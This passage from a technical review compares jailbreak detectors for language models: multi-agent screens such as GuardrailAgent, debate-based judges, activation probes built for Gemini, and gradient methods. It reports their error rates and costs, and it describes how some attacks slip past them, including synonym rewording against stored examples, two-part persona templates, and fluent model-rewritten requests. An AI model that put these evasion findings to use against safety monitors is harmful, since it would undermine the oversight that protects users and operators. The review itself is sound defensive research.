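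Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine models as the agents. Going from one agent to three lowered the attack success rate for four models and raised it for five. The false-alarm rate fell for seven, but only Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 33B improved on both measures. For most models, then, extra agents traded one kind of error for the other, much as moving a threshold does. With Llama 2 7B, three agents let through only 3.13% of attacks but flagged 37.32% of harmless answers. Adding Llama Guard as a fourth agent lowered the false-alarm rate to 6.80% but raised the attack success rate to 11.08%.

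In *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wit and Pang (2025) reproduced the experiment with GPT-3.5 in every role and added two more jailbreak templates. They used GPT-4.1 to label which answers were actually harmful.

| Jailbreak template | Harmful answers missed, one agent | Harmful answers missed, three agents | Harmless answers flagged, one agent | Harmless answers flagged, three agents |
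|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 190 | 41 of 190 | 27 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Persona | 5 of 116 | 31 of 116 | 200 of 274 | 3 of 274 |
| Two-part answer | 6 of 215 | 139 of 215 | 110 of 175 | 19 of 175 |

With three agents, the screen raised far fewer false alarms but missed far more harmful answers. In their summary, Wit and Pang credit the extra agents with reducing false negatives, but they treat harmless answers as the positive class, so their false negatives are what other papers call false alarms. All the questions were harmful, so the harmless answers were mostly refusals or evasive replies. The false-alarm rates would therefore differ on ordinary traffic.

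The two-part template gets two answers from the model, one in its normal voice and one in character. The first is often a refusal, and Wit and Pang think this refusal led the agents to accept the whole text. They also found that some of the misses were debatable. For example, GPT-4.1 had labelled as harmful a reply that only listed the programming languages common in malware. The 65% miss rate on this template is therefore probably somewhat too high, but a single agent missed only 3% of the same answers under the same labels.

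### How GuardrailAgent works

GuardrailAgent reads the prompt as well as the answer, and compares both with stored examples. In the tests, it had separate stores for about 2,400 prompts from public jailbreak collections, about 900 answers that jailbreaks had produced, and summaries of 30 research papers on attacks. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model.

When a prompt arrives, the input agent looks for similar entries in the prompt store and computes a score from the three closest. If the score is high, the agent refuses immediately. If the score is low, the agent checks whether the prompt fits any strategy in the summaries, and refuses if it does. Otherwise the prompt goes to the protected model.

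The output agent then checks whether the model has refused. If so, it passes the refusal along. If not, it compares the answer with the response store and blocks any answer that is too similar to a known harmful one.

The system adds to its stores in two ways. At an interval the operator chooses, it searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers, picks datasets by popularity, and adds their contents without human review. Also, when the output agent catches an attack that the input agent missed, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for the prompt store, so that the input agent can recognise similar prompts later.

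### Detection and false alarms

*GuardrailAgent* reports tests on three protected models with weak refusal training. On one of them, ChatGLM3-6B, the system detected 93.9% of attacks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. The input agent accounted for 93.1 percentage points of the system's detection rate and the output agent for the other 0.8. Detection fell to 87.8% when the agents ran on a different commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

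GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, against 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. This difference matters when attacks are rare. In a million messages containing 1,000 attacks, at the tested rates, GuardrailAgent would catch 939 attacks and raise about 16,000 false alarms, while Llama Guard 4 would catch 720 and raise about 1,000. About 6% of GuardrailAgent's flags would be correct, compared with 42% of Llama Guard 4's. The 42% figure is rough because Llama Guard 4 flagged only one harmless prompt in the test. Llama Guard 4 also ran at its default setting, and it might have caught more attacks at a setting that allowed as many false alarms as GuardrailAgent raised.

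The harmless prompts were easy, such as a request for help with an email to a professor. A chatbot wrote them all, some as role-plays. Real users also ask about drugs, weapons and crime for innocent reasons, and the test gives little idea of how often GuardrailAgent would refuse such requests.

A harder test used only jailbreaks that had drawn harmful content from ChatGLM3-6B. GuardrailAgent's input agent missed 13.7% of these, and its output agent caught 15.9% of the ones that got through, bringing total detection to 88.5%. AutoDefense caught 47.3% of the same attacks. It checks every answer, whereas GuardrailAgent's output agent sees only what the input agent has missed, so the 15.9% and 47.3% are not comparable measures of how well each reads answers. AutoDefense's result is still poor. In its own 2024 test, it stopped about 86% of harmful answers, but that test used one type of attack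 and a different protected model.

### Delay and cost

GuardrailAgent's input agent took 6.8 seconds per query and its output agent took 3.6, compared with 8.0 seconds for AutoDefense. An attack that the input agent recognises incurs only the first delay. Harmless messages normally go through both stages, so most users would wait an extra 10.4 seconds, longer than with AutoDefense. Most of that time was spent communicating with the commercial model's servers, so running a model locally might reduce it.

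The cost follows from the token counts. The input agent reads about 8,500 tokens and writes 1,600 per query, and the output agent reads 5,300 and writes 360. GPT-4.1-mini's price was $0.40 per million tokens read and $1.60 per million written, so

input stage: 8,500 × $0.40/10⁶ + 1,600 × $1.60/10⁶ ≈ $0.0060

output stage: 5,300 × $0.40/10⁶ + 360 × $1.60/10⁶ ≈ $0.0027

A query that stops at the input agent therefore costs about $0.006, and one that passes through both costs about $0.009. A million queries, nearly all of them harmless, would cost roughly $8,700. In Waibl and colleagues' figures, a guard model or a general-purpose judge costs $4 to $129 per million prompts. Prompt lengths differed between the studies, but those differences are very unlikely to explain a gap this large. Using o3 as the judge would cost about as much as GuardrailAgent, at $9,600 per million.

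Most of GuardrailAgent's cost comes from input tokens. Its two agents together process seven times as many input tokens as they generate, and far more than a typical prompt and answer contain. Shorter instructions or fewer stored examples per query would lower the cost but would also weaken detection by an unknown amount.

### How new were the attacks?

*GuardrailAgent* presents its system as able to adapt to unseen attacks. The main evidence is an experiment in which the input agent started with no stored knowledge and learned only through the feedback loop. It detected 3.3% of attacks at first and 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

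Most of this improvement came from attacks built on fixed templates. Once the store contained a few prompts from a template, the input agent detected nearly all the others, because they have similar wording and meaning. It improved much less on attacks that another language model rewrites repeatedly until one succeeds, since these vary more. Even with a full store, the system detected only 70% to 91% of such attacks, depending on the attack type and the protected model, compared with 49% to 67% for Llama Guard 4.

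The experiment measures how fast the system learns a family of attacks after the first examples arrive, when the family is no longer unseen. The 3.3% at the start is closer to a test of unseen attacks, though a harsh one, since an operator would not deploy the system empty. The loop also learns only from attacks that the output agent catches. In the harder test above, that agent caught about one in six of the successful attacks that reached it, and the rest would have added nothing to the store.

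The fully stocked system's stores probably already covered most of the attack techniques in the test, though the test prompts themselves may have been new. For at least seven of the ten attack types, either the prompt store includes a public collection containing prompts of that type or the strategy store summarises a paper describing the technique. All five automated attacks date from 2023, while the newest paper in the strategy store is from August 2025.

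The fairest test on unfamiliar attacks used more than 2,000 jailbreaks written by real users, a set that was not used to fill the stores. GuardrailAgent detected 87.5% of them and Llama Guard 4 detected 54.0%. But users copy and adapt each other's jailbreaks, so some may have closely resembled stored prompts. A stricter test would remove every prompt, answer and paper connected with one family of attacks and then measure detection on that family, as Hawkins and colleagues did with their classifier. Because the strategy store records when each paper appeared, researchers could also use only entries from before a chosen date and test on later attacks.

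The system did fairly well in a limited adaptive test. An attacker replaced words with synonyms until a prompt no longer resembled anything in the prompt store. This worked for 232 of 1,440 jailbreaks, but the strategy check then stopped all but 48, and only 20 of those drew harmful content from the model. Among the original jailbreaks, 4.9% had succeeded, so the rewording seems to have weakened the attacks. However, the attacker optimised only against the similarity score. An attacker who also used the input agent's final verdicts as feedback would be harder to stop.

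### A screen that remembers earlier turns

An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again, and a detector that checks each message separately has no record of the earlier attempts. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with four agents that share a history of the conversation.

The first agent, which they call the deferring agent, assigns a suspicion score. If f(xₖ) is its assessment of the message at turn k, the score at turn t is

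Sₜ = σ( Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ f(xₖ) )

where the sum runs over all turns so far, σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets how quickly old turns lose weight. If λ is 0.5 and each message has an assessment of 1, the score is 0.73 after one turn and 0.85 after three. Repeated attempts thus raise suspicion even if none is worse than the last.

The tempting agent writes a harmless decoy answer that looks helpful but is useless to the attacker. The forensic agent keeps a report on the attacker's behaviour. A system agent reads all of this and chooses whether to monitor, delay, mislead, refuse or escalate.

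Li and colleagues tested the screen on 5,200 attack prompts arranged in conversations, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 as the protected models. The attack success rate averaged 3.2%, which they report is 69% lower on average than the rates for five other defences. The best of the five, which makes the model put safety ahead of other goals, averaged 4.3%. This comparison leaves out the undefended models, so it does not show how much the screen contributed. In a separate test, they started with no defence and added the agents in stages. Results improved as they added agents and were best with all four.

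On an even mix of attacks and harmless messages, the screen detected 98% of the attacks and flagged 9% of the harmless ones. It added 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per turn. False alarms may do more harm here than with other detectors, because an innocent user might get a deliberately useless answer and take it for a real one. Ratings of ordinary conversations also fell, from 8.4 to 7.8 with GPT-5 and from 9.3 to 7.7 with DeepSeek-V3.

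In this study, "multi-turn" means that the attacker makes a complete jailbreak attempt in every turn and improves it after each failure. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that spread a harmful request over many innocent-looking turns. Their results therefore support keeping a history to defend against persistent attackers, but don't show whether the screen would detect a conversation that gradually becomes harmful.

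### What the agents' record explains

Every agent produces text that a reviewer can read, and in one case that text identifies the cause of a decision. When GuardrailAgent refuses a prompt because it resembles stored jailbreaks, the similarity score determines the verdict, and a reviewer can look up the jailbreaks that the prompt matched.

This makes some mistakes easy to diagnose. GuardrailAgent flagged a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because the closest stored "jailbreak" was a request for a travel itinerary with a budget and safety tips. The published part of that prompt contains nothing harmful. A request for a debugging exercise also matched a prompt asking the model to act as a coding mentor. *GuardrailAgent* attributes such errors to cautious matching, but a simpler explanation is that nobody removed the ordinary prompts from the public collections. An engineer who saw these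 matches could fix the false alarms at once by deleting the entries. The same bad examples would be much harder to trace with a fine-tuned classifier.

The agents' written analyses are less reliable as explanations. Wit and Pang quote the reasons agents gave, in setups of one, two and three, for accepting an answer about how criminals avoid surveillance. In every setup, the agents called the answer factual and said it did not promote crime. The three-agent record is longer but repeats this judgement, so a reviewer who disagreed would learn little more from it. Li and colleagues' forensic report is better organised, with fields for the attacker's strategy, the phase of the attack and its goal. But a language model fills in these fields, and an entry can be plausible without having influenced the decision.

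The swap test suggested above for GuardReasoner would be easy to run on AutoDefense because its agents send separate messages. A researcher could replace the intention analyser's message and leave everything else unchanged. None of these systems' developers appears to have published such a test.

### Several agents or simply more computation?

A screen with three agents generates more text than a single judge, and language models often do better when they generate more text before answering. Researchers therefore need to compare the three agents with a single agent that can generate the same amount of text to find out whether the division itself helps.

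Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide the most favourable evidence for agents on a safety task in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*. They collected 11,100 answers to plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and people rated how harmful each answer was. In their system, a critic argues that an answer is unsafe, a defender argues that it is safe, and a judge decides after up to three rounds. The system assesses answers for research, but an output detector also has to decide whether an answer is unsafe.

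They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 90% of answers and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. With the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B in all roles, the debate reached 0.733. GPT-4o, a much stronger model working alone, reached 0.759 at about twice the cost.

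| Debate rounds (Qwen3-14B) | Kappa | Cost per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $124 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $287 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $413 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $466 |

Three rounds of debate improved agreement substantially but cost 3.3 times as much as no debate. Lin and colleagues did not report results for the same spending without debate. A natural comparison would have been a majority vote among three independent verdicts from the zero-round version, which would cost about $372, less than the three-round debate. How a system uses its calls evidently matters too, because JailJudge, an earlier multi-agent judge, cost $430 with the same model and reached only 0.555, slightly below the version with no debate.

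*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) provides the missing comparison between debate and repeated sampling from one model, on general reasoning tasks. It tested 23 small open-weight models on arithmetic, school mathematics, academic questions, common-sense questions and short biographies. In the basic debate, three copies of a model answered, read each other's answers and revised over three rounds, producing nine answers. The control took nine independent answers from the same model and chose the most common one.

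Across the four tasks with automatic scoring, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4%, and a vote among nine answers from the same model 84.8%. Debate was no more accurate than the vote, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens and took 1.6 times as long because the agents had to reread each other's answers. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that one round gave about three quarters of the gain.

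*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found a more extreme case. On hard mathematics problems, one 8-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% alone, 20.7% in debate and 48.3% when it revised its own answers without seeing other agents' answers. Debate used more than twice as many tokens as self-revision.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about jailbreak screens. Mathematics problems have definite answers, and a vote works well when a model's errors are scattered. A jailbreak may push every copy of a model towards the same wrong verdict, in which case nine votes are no better than one. A critic told to look for harm might still notice it. Ferreira and colleagues also found that giving agents personas lowered accuracy, but their personas were styles of thinking, some of them eccentric, which are quite unlike the practical roles in AutoDefense.

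GuardrailAgent needs a different control because its agents have information that an ordinary judge lacks. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a defence against unauthorised data access, used the right design when it merged two agents into one and gave the merged agent the same information. The results were identical, but fixed rules had settled every incoming request without calling a language model, so the test could not show whether two agents reason better than one. For GuardrailAgent, the equivalent would be a single call to GPT-4.1-mini with the closest stored prompts and the strategy summaries in its instructions. If that call detected about as many attacks, an operator could keep the stores, the part that can be updated and inspected, and avoid most of the cost.

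## Probes on internal activations: the detectors built for Gemini

A probe needs far less computation than a multi-agent screen because it reuses the activations of the model it protects. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, uses probes in its public products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Experiments by Kramár and colleagues informed the design of these probes.

### How a linear probe works

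Suppose one layer of the model produces d activations for each token, and write xⱼ for the activations of token j. A linear probe has d learned weights, w, and a constant, b. Its score for the token is

zⱼ = w · xⱼ + b

where w · xⱼ is the weighted sum of the activations. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability:

pⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zⱼ))

With three activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1 and the probability is about 0.73. A real layer has thousands of activations per token.

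Training fits the probe's weights to prompts labelled as attacks or as harmless. If the probe assigns a prompt probability p of being an attack, the loss is −ln p when the prompt is an attack and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. An attack with p = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights. The protected model's parameters stay fixed. The labels apply to whole prompts, so the training data doesn't mark which tokens are harmful.

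A model's activations depend on what it has decoded from a text as well as on the text's characters. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, using harmful requests written in cipher. When the model could not decode the ciphers, their probe had an AUROC of about 0.60, little better than chance. After they fine-tuned the model to decode them, the same probe reached about 0.99 without retraining, close to its result on plain text. A probe may therefore miss an attack that the model can't decode, but such an attack is also unlikely to get a useful answer.

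### From token scores to one score

A detector needs one score for the whole prompt, which may have a million tokens. The simplest solution is to average the token scores:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ zⱼ

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) pools in the opposite order, combining the activations of all tokens before scoring the result. The order makes no difference for a linear probe with mean pooling, because the weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums. It does matter with max pooling, because taking the largest value of each activation separately can produce a combination that no single token had.

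The weakness of the mean shows up when a harmful request is a small part of a long text. Suppose that each token of a harmful sentence scores 6, every other token scores −2, and the detector flags a prompt if the pooled score is above 0. The harmful sentence has 20 tokens. In a 40-token prompt, the mean is 2 and the detector flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the mean is

(20 × 6 + 99,980 × (−2)) / 100,000 = −1.998

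while the same prompt without the harmful sentence has a mean of −2. No usable threshold separates them, since ordinary prompts differ from each other by far more than 0.002.

The next table applies other pooling methods to the same example. Its last column shows a long, harmless prompt in which one word, perhaps a technical term, scores 6.

| Pooling method | Short prompt, harmful sentence | Long prompt, harmful sentence | Long harmless prompt, one high-scoring word |
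|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Attention | 5.95 | −1.77 | −1.99 |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 6.00 | 6.00 | −1.20 |
| Maximum of rolling attention averages | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.54 |

Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A second set of learned weights, q, gives each token an importance aⱼ = q · xⱼ, and the pooled score is

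score = Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) zⱼ / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

In the example, high-scoring tokens have an importance of 5 and all others have 0, so each high-scoring token counts about 148 times as much as an ordinary one. That is plenty in the short prompt, but in the long one, the 99,980 ordinary tokens still hold 97% of the total weight. The gap in importance would have to be about 8.5 for the harmful sentence to hold half the weight, and longer prompts require larger gaps. Training a probe only on short prompts does not push it to develop gaps that large.

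Taking the maximum avoids dilution, because harmless text can't lower the highest score. But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the rest, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off the detector 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time.

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. It averages the scores in every stretch of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. A harmful sentence fills a whole stretch, while a stray word shares its stretch with nine harmless neighbours. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini uses this method with attention weights inside each stretch. For the stretch of w tokens that ends at token t,

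sₜ = Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) zⱼ / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ), summing over j = t − w + 1, …, t

and the final score is the largest sₜ. They use w = 10. As the last row of the table shows, attention inside the stretch can undo much of the protection against stray words, if the word that scores high also gets a high importance.

He and colleagues found that this happens in practice. Probes with maximum-like pooling tended to depend on a few high-scoring tokens, so they raised false alarms when harmless text contained sensitive scientific terms. The team built a probe that averages the eight highest-scoring stretches instead of using only the highest one, and added a training penalty for isolated spikes in harmless text. They compared it with a Gemini-style rolling attention probe on chemical-weapons requests, using a variant of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates. On a Llama 3.1 model, the Gemini-style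 probe scored 70.1% and theirs scored 81.7%. Their probe still did worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms, where the harmless terms that raise its score aren't isolated.

Smoothing the scores before taking a maximum also helps. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average scores over 16 tokens during training. When the probe runs, they use an exponential moving average, which is a weighted average of the new score and the previous average, with fixed weights, so they need to store only one number between tokens.

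Mean pooling can work well on ordinary answers, which are far shorter than a million-token prompt and so contain much less harmless text to dilute the signal. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested probes on answers generated by Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. On complete answers, mean pooling had the highest AUROC of the four methods tested, at 0.982 against 0.971 for rolling means. Rolling means did better when the probe had to raise an alarm while the model was still writing. They caught 91.3% of harmful answers and falsely flagged 1.7% of safe ones, while a probe that used only the latest token caught 61.8% and falsely flagged 14.5%.

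### Why a probe is cheap

Each weight in a linear probe takes one multiplication and one addition per token. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for a probe that uses every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. They put the model at 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, which gives

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier uses each of its parameters roughly once per token, so one with 4 billion parameters needs about 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many as the probe. Even if the model had twice as many layers, the classifier would need about 10,000 times as many.

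The Gemini probes take activations from a single layer of the model and pass them through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. Ten sets of attention weights then process the result. If the model's layer had 4,096 activations, for example, a probe would have about 420,000 weights and use 840,000 operations per token, which is still very little computation.

Attention pooling might seem to need a fresh calculation over the whole text every time a token arrives. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs only two stored numbers for each set of attention weights, the average so far, A, and the total weight so far, Z. When a new token arrives with importance a and score z,

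Z_new = Z + exp(a)

A_new = A + (exp(a) / Z_new) × (z − A)

The work per token is constant, so the total grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

Guan and colleagues estimated that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a guard model, added about 760,000 times as much computation as their rolling probe. Qwen3Guard was the better detector, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 96.8% of harmful answers in the test data and flagged 5.6% of safe ones, while the rolling probe caught 96.2% and flagged 12.2%.

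These ratios count only the computation that a probe adds to a model that is already running. If an operator can't get activations from the protected model and runs the text through a second model instead, that model's forward pass adds to the total. With a 32-billion-parameter second model, the pass would take roughly eight times as much computation as running the 4-billion-parameter guard model.

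Each new model also needs a newly trained probe, although the cipher experiment suggests that a probe can still work after its model is fine-tuned. Retraining is usually quick because probes are small. The probe that He and colleagues built has 262,000 parameters, while their fine-tuned classifier added about 90 million. Very long prompts make training harder because their activations take up so much memory. At 4,096 activations per token and two bytes per activation, a single layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues could not fit all their long training prompts into their processors' memory at once, so they had to build software to move the data in and out. Including long prompts raised the cost of training by a factor of 22.

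### The Gemini experiment

In an experiment published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues looked for a pooling method that works on long prompts without the cost of training on them. The protected model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the task was to flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. This is hard for any detector, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

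The training set was small: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The test included several kinds of prompt that were absent from training:

- harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made from coding requests and large bodies of public code
- attacks of similar length, with the harmful request before, after or inside the code
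- published jailbreak techniques, applied to the short attacks in the test set
- attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten, with an automated judge to check that the model's answer was still harmful

The test also had about 33,000 ordinary harmless prompts, some multi-turn attacks, and "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

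To compare detectors on a single number, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates eᵢ on the different sets into a weighted average,

error = Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts thus counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. The weights reflect how rare attacks are, and they also express a judgement that refusing an innocent security question now and then is acceptable.

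The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set. They used the same set to choose the threshold. For comparison, they also prompted Gemini models to act as classifiers. These models return a verdict directly, so they don't need a threshold.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, published jailbreaks | Missed, model-written attacks | Test error as printed |
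|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Attention probe, long prompts in training | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe (rolling attention) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
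| Maximum-pooled probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Applying the stated weights to the published columns does not give the printed totals, so the individual columns are more reliable than the totals.

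On long prompts, the results follow the pattern of the toy example. The mean-pooled linear probe missed nearly every attack, and the attention probe missed 88%. The maximum-pooled probe caught nearly all of them but raised false alarms on 7.8% of long harmless prompts. The rolling attention probe kept both error rates low. The published rates are consistent with a test of 231 long attacks, of which the selected probe missed 7, Flash 14 and the mean-pooled probe 229. The difference between the selected probe and Flash could easily be due to chance, but the mean-pooled probe missed far too many attacks for chance to explain its result.

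Some of the linear probe's other errors may come from poor training. In a side experiment with a different model and other classification tasks, the same training procedure gave a linear probe a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression, which uses the same kind of formula, reached about 0.95. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. Better settings would probably not have fixed the failure on long prompts, because the attention probe did very well in the side experiment and still missed most long attacks.

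Training on long prompts also solved the problem, with an error of 2.38%, but required far more computation. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. Both designs they kept use a form of maximum pooling. Because the search started from an attention probe, this gives some independent support for maximum pooling, although the feedback guiding the search included errors on long prompts. The final design's error of 2.53% was not reliably different from the selected probe's.

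### Jailbreaks and rewritten attacks

The selected probe missed 2.4% of the published jailbreaks, and Flash missed 8.7%. None of the jailbreak techniques were in the training data, so the attacks were unseen by that standard. But the probe missed 8.6% of the short attacks without a jailbreak. Adding a jailbreak made them easier for the probe to detect and hardly changed Flash's miss rate.

One possible explanation is that the probe responds partly to the form of a jailbreak, which is unusual text whatever it asks for. The experiment didn't test this, because none of its harmless prompts were in jailbreak form. If the selected probe flags harmless requests in that form, as some detectors in BELLS did, it has a 2.4% miss rate but also raises false alarms that the test did not measure. An operator might accept those false alarms, because few ordinary users write such prompts.

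The probe did worse than Flash, however, on attacks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, missing 42% of them against Flash's 21%. These prompts embed the harmful request in a fluent narrative and lack the odd formatting of many published jailbreaks. The probe also missed more multi-turn attacks than Flash, 26% against 14%, and its training data contained only 41 examples of such attacks. An operator who expects determined attackers should give more weight to the probe's poor results on new wording, which a capable model can produce on demand, than to its good results on old techniques that anyone can copy.

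Even this test does not measure adaptive attacks, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each prompt in one attempt. Kramár and colleagues had first tried a version in which the attacking model had ten turns and learned after each whether it had succeeded. The attacker did no better than ten independent first attempts would have. This result is better evidence that the automated attacker was weak than that the detectors were strong, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

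### How firm is the ranking?

The ranking of the detectors depends on the weights. In an earlier round, Kramár and colleagues weighted missed attacks at 1 instead of 5, but changed this because the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through. With the earlier weights, the selected probe's reported error is 0.88%, lower than Flash's 1.32%.

The reversal happens because the probe has an adjustable threshold. When missed attacks matter less, the probe can run at a higher threshold and raise fewer false alarms, whereas Flash's verdicts stay fixed. The selected probe's false alarms on ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, while its misses on the model-written attacks rose to 70%. An operator with a strict limit on false alarms might prefer the probe even without considering cost, but would miss many more attacks.

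Random variation adds further doubt. For probes, the error bars show how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best. For Flash, which they ran once, the bars show only the uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts. Most of the bars overlap. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their results, the selected probe beat the mean-pooled linear probe every time but beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. This is strong evidence that pooling matters, but it gives little indication of which of the better probes is best.

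### Passing uncertain cases to Flash

A probe's score also indicates which prompts need a more expensive check. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that passes prompts scoring below a lower threshold, flags those scoring above an upper one, and sends the rest to Flash for a decision.

To choose the thresholds, they sorted the validation prompts by probe score. They started with every prompt going to Flash, then reassigned prompts to the probe from both ends of the list. At each step they chose the end that added less error per Flash call saved. Reassigning a prompt can reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

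The best cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that 8% of prompts went to Flash and in another that about 3% did. The lower figure fits the cost better, though the cost also depends on how long those prompts were. Sending more prompts to Flash than the best cascade did made the results worse. Cascades that used the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Flash did worse at every level of spending. The error bars are again wide and overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

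An attack that gets a very low first score never reaches the second detector, as in a cascade of text classifiers. Anthropic's deployed cascade also depends on a probe to decide which exchanges get a second check. Kramár and colleagues do not report how many of the rewritten attacks missed by the probe scored between the two thresholds, and so would have reached the second detector.

### What token scores explain

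A probe can show where in a text its score rises, although it gives no reasons in words. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring each token before averaging allows a heatmap to colour the tokens that raised the result. With rolling means, the ten-token stretch with the highest average decides the verdict. This helps someone reviewing a flag on a 900,000-token prompt.

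The heatmap doesn't identify the concept behind the score. Suppose a probe flags the question about the Equifax breach and the score peaks at the name of the software flaw. The probe may be detecting an intention to attack, security vocabulary in general, or the style of the prompts in its training set, and any of these would produce the same peak. The false alarms on technical terms reported by He and colleagues show that vocabulary is a serious possibility. Tests on other datasets are needed to find out whether a probe has learned quirks of its training set.

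The location of a peak can also mislead. A token's activations depend on all the text before it, so a high score on an ordinary word may come from a sentence several paragraphs earlier. A reviewer can check by removing the earlier sentence and running the prompt again. If the peak disappears, the highlighted word was not the cause.

The Gemini probes are harder to analyse than a linear probe. A linear probe has one weight for each activation, so an engineer can list the activations that contributed most. Engineers can't make such a list for the selected probe, because a neural network mixes the activations before ten sets of attention weights use them. They could instead train the probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often describe these features in words, but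 the descriptions are guesses that also need testing.

In a cascade, an operator can ask Flash to explain its verdicts, but Flash checks only a few prompts. When the probe passes or flags a prompt by itself, a reviewer has only the token scores to explain the decision.

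## Gradient methods: GradSafe and Gradient Cuff

Gradients measure how a model's output would change if its inputs or weights changed slightly, whereas a probe uses only the model's current activations. Gradients may therefore show that a model is close to refusing even when it is about to comply. GradSafe computes gradients exactly with a backward pass. Gradient Cuff estimates their size by sampling many replies, and Token Highlighter uses gradients to find the words that most affect the reply.

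### How GradSafe scores a prompt

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, built their detector on the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. GradSafe pairs each prompt x with the one-word reply "Sure" and computes the loss

L(x) = −ln p("Sure" | x)

If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 2%, the loss is about 3.9. A backward pass then computes the gradient without the model generating a reply.

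GradSafe divides the gradient of each parameter matrix into its rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices for Llama 2. Most are of little use for detection, so a one-time set-up stage selects the useful ones with four reference prompts. Two harmless prompts ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets. The two unsafe prompts are a plain request for fake news and a jailbreak that asks for pornography.

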